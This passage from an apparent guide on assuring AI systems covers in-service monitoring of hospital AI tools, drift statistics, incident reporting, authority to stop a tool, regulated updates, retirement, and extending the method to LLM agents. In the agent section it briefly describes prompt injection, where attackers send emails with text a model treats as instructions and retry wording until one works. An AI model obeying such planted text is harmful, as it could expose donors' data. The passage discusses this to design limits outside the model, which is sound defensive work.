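After its first test, the hospital knows that the tool probably detects about 92% of bleeds, may do badly on the oldest scanner and has not yet met the minimum. The hospital could reject the tool, run it silently on new scans until there are enough cases, or begin limited use on the newer scanners while radiologists keep to a maximum waiting time for every scan, flagged or not. Limited use is reasonable if the maximum waiting time protects patients whose bleeds the tool misses. Whoever signs the decision should write down that reason, the remaining doubts and the results that would end the trial.

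The hospital should then name one person to monitor the tool, with a deputy to cover holidays. The supplier cannot do this job, because it doesn't see what happens to the patients and has an interest in reporting that the tool works well. A committee that meets every quarter is too slow. A senior radiologist would be suitable, given a few paid hours a week to do the work, access to the logs and the authority to switch the tool off.

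That person also has to ask from time to time whether the hospital should keep using the tool. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released its better model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first one.

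## Monitoring the system in service

Whoever watches the hospital's head scan tool has to know what to measure, how bad a figure must get before it matters, and what to do then. The assurance case supplies most of the list, because it records the assumptions behind its claims. Each assumption needs an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action, all agreed before release. For the head scan tool, the list might begin like this:

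| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans come from scanners on which the hospital tested the tool | Scans from any other scanner or software version | One scan | Imaging systems manager | Return those scans to the normal queue |
| The tool flags about 14% of scans | Share flagged each month | Below 10% or above 18% | Lead radiologist | Review a sample within two days |
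| Radiologists read unflagged scans in time | Longest wait | The agreed maximum | Duty manager | Call in a second radiologist |
| The tool detects at least 90% of bleeds | Running total of confirmed misses | A level set before release | Lead radiologist | Suspend the tool and investigate |

The 14% assumes that one scan in 20 shows bleeding, and that the tool flags 92% of those and 10% of the rest.

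UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and the result counts for or against a particular claim in the safety case. The number of scans processed this year is not such an indicator, because it has no threshold and is not tied to a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes how the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications. An owner needs both kinds, because accidents are certain evidence but arrive late.

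*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The title of an interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, describes the result when nobody is assigned responsibility for monitoring.

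A system's requirements can go out of date even while the system still meets them. Paterson and colleagues therefore separate online monitoring, which compares the model's performance with its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, in which people reconsider whether the requirements still fit. Suppose traffic doubles on the roads that the delivery van crosses. The van may still miss only one stop sign in 100,000, but each miss is now more likely to end in a collision, so the limit on missed signs is too loose. The owner should review the requirements at fixed intervals and whenever the roads, staff or equipment change.

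### Changed inputs

Drift shows up only across many decisions, so a guard that checks one decision at a time will miss it. The easiest kind to detect is a change in the inputs. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of LDH, an enzyme measured in blood tests.

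One common method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares old and new values of one input. For every possible value x, it takes the share of results at or below x in each set, and finds the largest gap:

D = largest value of |old share at or below x − new share at or below x|

With n old results and m new ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if:

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

For 1,000 old and 1,000 new results, the threshold is 0.061. If 60% of the old results were at or below 200 units and only 52% of the new ones are, the gap is at least 0.08, which triggers an alarm. With 100,000 results in each set, a gap of 0.006 is enough to trigger one, though it would rarely matter to a patient. A hospital that tested 48 inputs every month at this level would also get two or three false alarms a month by chance. It should use a stricter level and ignore gaps too small to affect the predictions.

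An alarm about inputs is only a reason to look further, since a new clinic might have brought in younger patients on whom the tool works just as well. Clalit's team rightly followed up by running the model on past data from June 2023 to September 2024 with and without a correction for the shifted values, which isolates the effect of the shift on the predictions.

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast screening tool whose recall rate tripled to nearly half of all studies after a routine upgrade to the mammography software changed the contrast and image processing. Staff could see the problem from the share of flagged images alone, without knowing which women had cancer.

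### Changed relations between inputs and answers

Harm can also occur while the inputs look the same as before. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines that change the link between predictors and outcomes. If a new drug prevents most complications in patients with a certain blood result, their results look the same but their risk is lower, so the model raises too many alarms. No test on the inputs can detect this, so the hospital has to compare predictions with confirmed outcomes.

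A running-total test does this case by case. Take the hospital's other tool, which decides who sees a specialist and may miss no more than 2% of ill patients. To watch for a rise to 4%, the hospital starts at zero and updates a total after each confirmed case:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

score for a miss = ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = +0.69

score for a detected case = ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.02

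The total cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good performance doesn't hide a later decline. With an alarm level of 3, five misses among 27 consecutive ill patients are enough to trigger it. If the miss rate has doubled to 4%, the alarm comes after about 300 confirmed cases on average. If it is still 2%, a false alarm comes about once every 3,400 cases.

### Changed use by people

People can change how they use a tool even when the tool stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that they respond less to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies. Users can also rely on a tool too much. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer saw an abnormality on a child's head scan but told nobody, assuming that the triage tool would flag it. The tool was not approved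 for children. The child had a bleed, and the report came several hours late.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking how often users override a system and how quickly they respond. These figures are ambiguous, since fewer overrides of a scan-reading tool could mean that it has improved or that radiologists have stopped checking it. To find out which, a hospital could regularly mix past scans that the tool got wrong into a training session and count how many of the errors radiologists catch.

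### How long it takes to notice

A doubling of the miss rate sounds easy to spot. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 4%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of confirmed ill patients it needs is:

((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02))² ≈ 390

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. If 1% of patients are ill, the hospital has to screen about 39,000 people to find 390 cases. At 100 patients a day, that takes more than a year, during which the tool would miss about 16 ill patients instead of eight. The running total helps only a little, because finding 300 cases still requires screening 30,000 patients.

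Larger failures become apparent sooner. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes only about 40 confirmed cases. Ten hospitals that pooled their results could detect the smaller rise in about six weeks, but the average might hide a fault confined to one hospital's scanner.

### Late, missing and misleading labels

The calculation assumes that the hospital learns who was ill. At a 4% miss rate, one screened patient in 2,500 is ill and wrongly cleared, and the hospital may find out only if that patient returns. A check of 1,000 cleared patients chosen at random would probably find no such patients. If missed patients go elsewhere, the tool will seem more accurate than it is. A correct alert can also be counted as a false alarm if nurses treat the patient in time to prevent deterioration.

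Labels also take a lot of time to obtain. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls the time needed for manual review prohibitive and notes that radiologists often resist verifying results as they work. Language models can label cases from the radiology reports instead, but small errors matter when illness is rare. If 390 of 39,000 patients are ill and the labelling model wrongly marks 1% of the healthy ones as ill, it adds about 386 false cases. The screening tool will correctly clear most of those healthy patients, but each correct result will be counted as a missed case.

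The Royal College of Radiologists advises that comparisons over time may not need experts to settle every case, provided the method stays the same. That is reasonable for common findings. When misses are rare, however, a rise from eight to 16 real misses would be hidden by hundreds of false ones, so a person has to check each apparent miss before it is counted.

While the hospital waits for labels, it can watch for warning signs that don't depend on them. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the models stayed the same. Labels arrived after one to three days for the system that predicted transfers to intensive care, and after two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis. The table shows how the intensive care system's performance declined.

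| Period | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| First six months | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Later | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. A slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high relative to low ones. In the first six months, the model ranked patients almost as well as before, but the risks it predicted were already less reliable, which matters if nurses act on every risk above a fixed level.

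This loss of calibration was associated most strongly with missing inputs and only weakly with changes in patients' demographics. A hospital can count missing inputs on the day they occur. Results from four systems in one organisation don't provide a threshold that others can copy, so each hospital has to measure how much its own figures normally vary.

Not all AI models degrade with time. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, the widely repeated claim that over 90% do comes from tests of 128 combinations of models and data sets from several fields. Of these combinations, 91% degraded, but the paper warns that the figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will.

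### More false alarms at the same accuracy

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which of its more than five million primary care patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compares the algorithm's scores from 2016 to 2020 with what happened to the patients, and counts the top tenth of scores as high risk.

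In 2016, 18.3% of the patients the algorithm classed as high-risk went into hospital or died within 90 days. By 2020, only 14.3% did, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. The algorithm's accuracy was 89.9% in both years and its AUC remained stable, so a manager who watched only those measures would have seen no problem.

Most of the fall came from a drop in the share of all patients who went into hospital or died, from 3.76% to 2.97%. The algorithm still flagged a tenth of patients and caught about 48% of the real cases, so the share of flagged patients who were real cases should have fallen in proportion, from 18.3% to 14.5%, which is close to the observed figure. Kolla and colleagues also found shifts in 19 inputs, but retraining the algorithm without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift. Flagging fewer patients might have helped more than a new model.

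The meaning of the outcome may also have changed. During the pandemic, some patients who would normally have been hospitalised probably stayed at home, and the study would count them as false positives. Before deciding that a model has failed, the owner should check whether "hospitalised" still identifies the same kind of patient.

### Updating confidence during operation

An alarm doesn't tell the owner how far to lower their confidence in the assurance case. Herd and Heinemann propose a calculation. They describe confidence in a claim by belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures:

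belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

One example is a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief was 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. The uncertainty was then increased by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

During operation, the software examines ten frames at a time. A frame fails if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method first adds the ten results to the earlier evidence, which reduces uncertainty. If any frames failed, it then moves some belief in the claim to disbelief. Two failures in ten frames give a disbelief of 0.17 for that window, so belief in the claim might fall by about a sixth at once. Ordinary Bayesian counting would barely change that belief, because two failures are few compared with 2,440 test results.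 Herd and Heinemann chose the penalty so that safety staff would respond quickly.

In a test of the method in the CARLA driving simulator, belief in the claim fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without failures, and a short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The results, mostly graphs of a few scenarios, confirm that the calculation reacts as designed, but the experiment did not test whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

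The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because a poor choice could lower belief in the claim even when the detector is performing as claimed. When only one cone is in view, missing it makes the whole frame a failure. A detector that misses 4.3% of cones, the rate found in testing, would then incur a penalty in about 36% of ten-frame windows if its misses were independent. Because of the penalty, readers also should not treat the result as the probability that the claim is true.

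Unlike the simulator, a real road has no record of where every cone is. A developer could still count the cones that the detector first reports at 20 metres when it should have found them at 60, but this count would leave out any cone the detector never reports. Somebody also has to check that the monitoring works, because a lack of alarms could mean that the log is broken.

### Hazards found in use

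Paige Prostate Suite, the prostate cancer tool that sometimes marked too little tissue, shows why people must review the original hazards as well as the performance figures. The tool examines images of biopsy slides, classifies each slide, highlights the most suspicious point, fades out tissue it rates as harmless and grades any cancer. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, studied its use at one of three NHS trusts. They traced each slide from biopsy to diagnosis and asked what would happen if the tool's output were missing, unwanted, late or wrong.

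They identified eight hazards. The team replaced a general entry in the developer's hazard log, for wrong measurement or grading of cancer, with four more precise ones. Three concerned the faded overlay, which could mark too little of a tumour, too much, or only healthy tissue. The US regulator had approved a version without this overlay. The fourth, a grade that differed from the pathologist's, arose from using the detection and grading modules together. Jia and colleagues' own term for such hazards, "more refined", is more accurate than Paterson and colleagues' description of them as new.

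The hospital had also introduced a risk by removing patients' identities before sending images to the tool, because a result could then return to the wrong patient's record. A unique link for each patient now reduces that risk.

The hazards occurred with real patients. On one slide, the tool correctly reported cancer but highlighted a harmless spot. The real tumour, 0.6 mm long, was elsewhere, and the overlay included it. In an earlier study without the overlay, a pathologist changed a correct cancer diagnosis to benign after the tool pointed to the wrong place.

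Jia and colleagues rate the severity of this hazard as negligible, partly because pathologists rarely rely on the highlighted point alone. They would raise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide. Two of the seven authors work for the tool's maker, and the ratings are the team's judgement, so the hospital has good reason to test the assumption that pathologists look beyond the highlighted point. It could measure how much of each slide they view at high magnification, and review the rating if the figure falls.

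### Reporting incidents and near misses

A single report can reveal a hazard that would take years to appear in the statistics. The Royal College of Radiologists counts an event as an adverse incident if it caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. A radiologist who spots a bleed that the tool ranked last should therefore report it even if the patient is unharmed.

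A fault report should include the software version, the scanner, the tool's output and what the staff did. The hospital should keep the original scan so that the developer can reproduce the fault. In the UK, the college advises staff to report faults through both the hospital's system and the national regulator's Yellow Card scheme, independently of the supplier. The manufacturer has separate legal duties to monitor its product.

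The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It may rise because staff have learned to recognise failures, or fall because staff stopped reporting when nobody replied. The hospital should tell each person who files a report what it found, and compare the reports with the results of a random audit.

### Who may restrict or stop the system

Staff should not have to debate who has authority while patients are waiting. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping. For the head scan tool, the rules might be:

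| Trigger | Who may act | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the tool and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% | Lead radiologist | Review the disputed cases and sample more scans |
| Failures cluster on one scanner or in one patient group | Lead radiologist | Stop using the tool for those scans |
| The running total reaches its alarm level, or the tool may have contributed to serious harm | Any radiologist on duty | Switch the tool off and return to the normal queue |

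The first trigger uses the Royal College of Radiologists' own illustrative figures. Regulators can impose restrictions too.

Restarting the tool should be harder than stopping it, because an unnecessary stop slows sorting for some hours, whereas a delay in stopping may lead to a death. A restart should need approval from the executive who accepted the risk at release, after they have seen what went wrong and what has changed. Stopping is safe only if the hospital can manage without the tool, so staff should practise working without it, especially if the hospital has cut evening cover since the tool arrived.

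The remedy should depend on the cause of the problem. The breast screening tool needed a new threshold for the upgraded software. After the problem with the child's scan, the hospital kept the tool for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the list. Retraining would have been slower in both cases, and the hospital would have needed fresh evidence for the new model.

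## Updating the system without losing the evidence

Test results come from a particular version of the system, running on particular equipment in a particular place. When any of these changes, only some of the results still apply. Developers who discard all the old evidence will put off even updates that fix faults, because gathering fresh evidence takes months, but those who keep all of it will eventually rely on results that no longer describe the system.

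### How a change undoes earlier evidence

Retraining can alter every weight in a model. If the van's developer adds 5,000 photographs of snowy stop signs and retrains the detector, the new detector may find more signs in snow but fewer in low sun, even though the low-sun photographs haven't changed. So miss rates and proofs for the old network don't apply to the new one.

A new software library can change the results even if the weights stay the same. Some image libraries store red first and others blue, so an update that swaps the order would make a red stop sign appear blue to the detector. A new camera with a wider lens makes signs look smaller, so a van that judges distance by size will place them too far away. Moving the same van to a new site changes the signs, hedges and drivers it encounters.

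| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Miss rates in every slice, proofs about the network | Brake tests, proofs about the checker |
| New image library | Outputs on the same images, speed on the van's computer | Label checks, hazard list |
| New camera | Miss rates, distance errors, relevance of the training images | Brake tests, map checks |
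| New town | Number of signs per hour, map accuracy, collision estimates | Proofs about code, speed tests |

### A procedure for changes

1. Classify the change by the claims it could affect, whatever its size. Changing one digit of a confidence threshold can matter more than redesigning the operator's whole screen.
2. Trace the claims that depend on what changed. Each piece of evidence in the assurance case should name the model, software, equipment and place, so that the team can find every result obtained with the old camera.
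3. Rerun the tests behind those claims, plus a short test of the whole van in case the records omit a dependency.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, and list every case where the results differ.
5. Release in stages. The new version first runs silently beside the old one, then controls a few vans.
6. Keep the old version ready to reinstall, and practise going back to it.

A short trial stage catches only large faults, so tests before release have to catch the smaller ones. In a 40-hour week, 25 vans meet about 5,000 stop signs. A detector at its limit of one miss in 2,000 would miss two or three of them. If an update raised the rate to one in 200, the vans would miss about 25, and the team would soon notice. A rise to one in 1,000 would mean about five misses, which a detector at its limit could also produce in an unlucky week.

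Going back to the old software isn't always possible. It may not work with the new camera, or it may have a security hole that the update closed. The only safe response may then be to take the vans off the road, and the owner should know this before approving the update.

### A better average with 30 new failures

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's head scan tool offers a new version. The hospital runs both versions on 1,000 past scans with confirmed bleeding. The old version misses 100 bleeds and the new one misses 80.

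| | New version finds the bleed | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 870 | 30 |
| Old version missed it | 50 | 50 |

The new version is probably better on average. It found 50 bleeds that the old version missed, and missed 30 that the old version found. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. But the totals alone would not show the 30 new misses.

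The next step is to find out who those 30 patients are. Suppose 25 of them are aged 80 or over, compared with only five of the 50 corrected cases.

| Patients | Bleeds | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| 80 and over | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |

An update to a tool that detects bleeds on scans might halve the miss rate for younger patients and double it for older ones. New failures can also be more dangerous than old ones because staff don't expect them. Radiologists who have used the tool for a year may have learned to check for the tiny bleeds it misses, but they have no reason to distrust it on cases it used to get right.

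The hospital can set a limit on new failures for each group of patients, have a radiologist look at all 30 scans, and reject the update if it misses large bleeds that the old version found. Banning new failures altogether would block nearly every update. Even if the new version had missed none of the 900 bleeds that the old one found, the rule of three means that its true rate of new failures could still be as high as one in 300 such cases.

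### How much old evidence carries over

A change of season is easier to analyse than a retrained model because the vehicle stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has driven in a city through winter without failure and will now drive there in summer. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method for combining prior beliefs with evidence of failure-free operation.

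In the paper's example, the assessor wants to claim that the vehicle fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

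Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added, because winter driving cannot show whether the system performs worse in summer.

Assessors should recalculate the percentages before relying on them. For 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the paper reports a worst-case confidence of 84.4%. But the stated beliefs also allow an 80% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000, which gives a lower figure:

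(0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 82.7%

If the "no worse" belief is wrong, a developer who relies on the winter record can miss a summer fault. Suppose low evening sun makes the vehicle fail in one in 500 summer scenarios, twice the claimed limit. A developer who tests 320 summer scenarios has a 53% chance of seeing no failure. Testing only 200, and relying on 1,000 winter scenarios to replace the other 120, raises that chance to 67%. The assessor's 10% doubt allows for this possibility, but a claim of 99% confidence would have allowed for it much less.

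The developer should therefore keep checking the belief. If difficult scenarios turn out to make up 15% of summer driving, the main reason for reusing the winter evidence no longer holds. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so nobody should apply the figure of 120 to a retrained model.

### Approving changes in advance

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise specific changes before the manufacturer makes them. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Its separate guidance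 for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, was still a draft in May 2026.

The FDA's December 2024 version of the AI guidance recommends that a plan cover a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For the head scan tool, a plan might cover retraining on new scans or adding another make of scanner, but not a new medical purpose. The FDA will also consider updates that software installs automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries for them.

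The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original and the latest one to prevent a slow decline. If each version could be two percentage points worse than the last, a tool that started with a sensitivity of 95% could fall to 85% after five updates.

A version that fails the agreed tests must not go into use. The manufacturer may repeat the tests if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, but a team under pressure can usually find an excuse to retest, so an assessor should read the records of failed tests.

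### An update under such a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing test result. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

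| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 49 | 46 |
| False alarms | 29 | 26 |
| Total errors | 78 | 72 |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 made six fewer errors overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The paper's paired test gives a p-value of 1.00, but that figure fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. Comparing the eight corrections with the two new errors gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence of improvement.

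The plan required the data to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the tool correctly clears). That limit is loose for a tool that already misses more than half the cases. The researchers, who include IMVARIA staff, also reused the patients from the original trial. This makes the comparison efficient, but the same patients provide less independent evidence with each update.

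### How often manufacturers use the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The counts are compatible, and the percentages probably differ partly because the studies selected devices differently.

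For 72% of the plans, public documents covered all four parts that Dabek and colleagues looked for. Where the documents explained how users would learn about changes, 70% mentioned revised labels or instructions and only 30% mentioned direct messages. A hospital could easily miss a change announced in a manual, so it has good reason to require direct notice in the contract. These figures don't show whether the plans make devices safer.

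### The EU's test of substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the supplier set out in advance do not count.

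This resembles the American plan, but the FDA reviews that plan before the manufacturer can use it. Many EU suppliers will assess their own systems, so their planned changes may get no outside review.

A buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the supplier's legal duties, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A hospital should therefore take legal advice before retraining a tool on its own scans.

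It is still unclear how strictly regulators will apply the test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of suppliers and users. The high-risk rules don't start to apply until December 2027.

### Reassessing every release

A company that updates its software every week cannot rebuild an assurance case by hand each time. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Xiaofei Zhao proposes automating much of this work. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record of the property, its measured value, the test conditions and a hash of the tested file. Links between records show which claims depend on others. When a developer changes a file, the assurance software rechecks only the claims that depend on it and blocks the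 release if a result breaks a rule.

Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%. The developer adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and the software calculates a new figure without retesting the whole collection:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 92%

This is correct for a document chosen at random. But if half of users' questions concern the new documents, the documents behind the answers are only 87.5% accurate on average.

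Another rule gives a combination of two models the lower of their scores. If one withstands 80% of attacks and the other 60%, the pair scores 60%, which Zhao calls conservative. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, and they fail on different attacks, it withstands only 40%.

In the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% after release, and the software automatically restores the previous version. The rate has probably risen because users have started asking about topics the documents don't cover well. The previous version may have the same gap, so restoring it might not help.

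Evidence for such methods is still limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and controlling AI systems, and found many prototypes but few long-term trials in real use.

### What automatic approval can decide

Software can reliably check whether every required test ran, whether each result is within its limit, and whether the file about to be deployed is the one the team tested. People tend to skip these checks when a deadline is close.

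Software that applies fixed rules cannot determine whether the limits are right or whether photographs from one town represent another. It will also miss any hazard that nobody listed. For the head scan tool, somebody has to judge whether finding 50 more bleeds justifies missing 30 that the old version found. For matters that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes a signed expert review that the software cannot bypass. The signature will add little unless the reviewer sees the new failures as well as the overall result.

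Frequent releases also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck, just as testing many slices does. The release log should therefore include every failed attempt, and the tests should become stricter as attempts accumulate.

Software can reasonably block any release on its own. It should approve a release on its own only if people planned that type of change in advance, the new version passed on each slice of the test data as well as on average, and staff can quickly reverse the release.

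### Retiring the system

Continued use of a system can become impossible to justify even when the system shows no fault. The supplier may stop fixing security holes, or a hospital may stop confirming which patients were ill, so that nobody can tell whether its diagnostic tool still works. Each approval should have an expiry date, so that continued use requires someone to review the evidence and sign again. If nobody can renew the evidence, the owner should retire the system.

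Before switching off an algorithm, the owner has to find out what else depends on it. IMVARIA cannot simply retire Fibresolve's first version, because the second version falls back on it when the breathing test or other patient details are missing, as happened for 29 of 300 patients. Staff also need a replacement or a manual procedure that they have practised.

The owner and supplier should agree who will keep:

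- the final model and its software, in a form that still runs
- the assurance case, approvals and test results, including failures
- logs showing which version was in use on each date
- incident reports and the reason for retirement

They should delete personal data that they no longer need for these purposes.

The FDA's 2024 guidance cites a rule that manufacturers keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after its commercial release. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. A system that stays in use longer than expected could outlast both periods.

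In England, a person injured as a child can usually sue until the age of 21, so if a van hits a five-year-old, the van's owner may need the records up to 16 years later.

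## Applying the method to general-purpose models and agents

A stop-sign detector does one job, but people use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for thousands of jobs, many of which the developers never considered. An agent is a language model that also acts through tools. It might search a database, run a program or send an email, then use the result to choose its next step.

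Much of the method applies unchanged. The owner of an agent still has to write down the need, list the hazards, set a tolerable failure rate, keep records of each version and name someone who can switch the system off. Other parts are weaker because suppliers seldom disclose their training data and mathematical proofs don't yet cover whole language models. Testing still works, but several of its assumptions become doubtful, so the owner has to rely more on the software and people around the model.

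### A claim about one application

Nobody can list every hazard of a system that might be asked to do anything, so the owner should make the claim about one application and limit its task, data and permissions.

A hypothetical charity wants an assistant to answer the 50,000 emails it receives each year from donors asking about their gifts. A testable claim is that, with 95% confidence, release 2.3 of the assistant will reveal another donor's personal data in fewer than one reply in 3,000. The claim covers English-language emails about the sender's own gifts over the next 12 months, and it specifies the exact version and settings of the model.

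Suppose the charity tests the assistant on 10,000 realistic emails and finds no disclosures. By the rule of three, the disclosure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so the result supports the claim but not the statement "the assistant cannot reveal another donor's data". There could still be up to 15 disclosures a year. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take 150,000 tests with no disclosures.

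Even the weaker claim needs 10,000 different emails. If the testers wrote 500 and made 20 versions of each by changing the names, they have little more than 500 independent tests, and there could still be 300 disclosures a year. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who can send an email containing text that the model treats as an instruction from the charity, and will keep trying new wording until something works.

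### Limits outside the model

The charity can get much closer to "cannot" by changing what the assistant is able to reach.

| Hazard | Instruction to the model | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A reply reveals another donor's data | "Discuss only this donor's gifts" | The donor logs in, and ordinary software gives the model that donor's record and no other |
| The assistant changes a donor's bank details | "Never change payment details" | Read-only access to the record |
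| The assistant refunds too much | "Refund no more than £50" | The payment system rejects larger refunds |
| A wrong letter goes to thousands of people | "Ask before sending" | The assistant writes drafts, and staff send them |

A model usually follows its instructions, but the limits in the last column don't depend on it doing so. An attacker who logs in as himself and tricks the model gets only his own record. The claim that the model cannot open anyone else's record now depends on conventional code, which engineers can inspect and may be able to prove correct.

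The model could still disclose someone else's private information in a few ways. A note in one donor's record might mention her sister's illness, or a fault might mix up two conversations. If the supplier trained the model on the charity's records, the model might reproduce them without opening a file. The charity has to check each of these possibilities, but there are few enough to make that practical.

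These limits make the assistant less useful, so somebody will eventually want to relax them. If a fundraising manager asks for the assistant to search all donors for wealthy relatives, the main argument for the claim no longer holds. The charity should treat that request as a new application, even though the model is the same.

### No natural operating domain

Emails have no obvious scales like the rain, light and speed that engineers can use to describe a van's surroundings. People are also poor at guessing which emails will be difficult for a model.

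*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill but differ in surface details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

The types of question that people did worst on tended to be the ones models did best on, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. A charity that tested a model only on the emails its staff consider tricky could therefore miss the ones the model handles badly.

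Small changes of wording or layout also affected the results. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together had 11 in 324 tries. The charity should therefore draw its tests from real emails, including badly written ones and those with photographed receipts, and test several versions of each important request.

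### Answers that vary between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times and used the results to calculate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
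|---|---|---|---|---|
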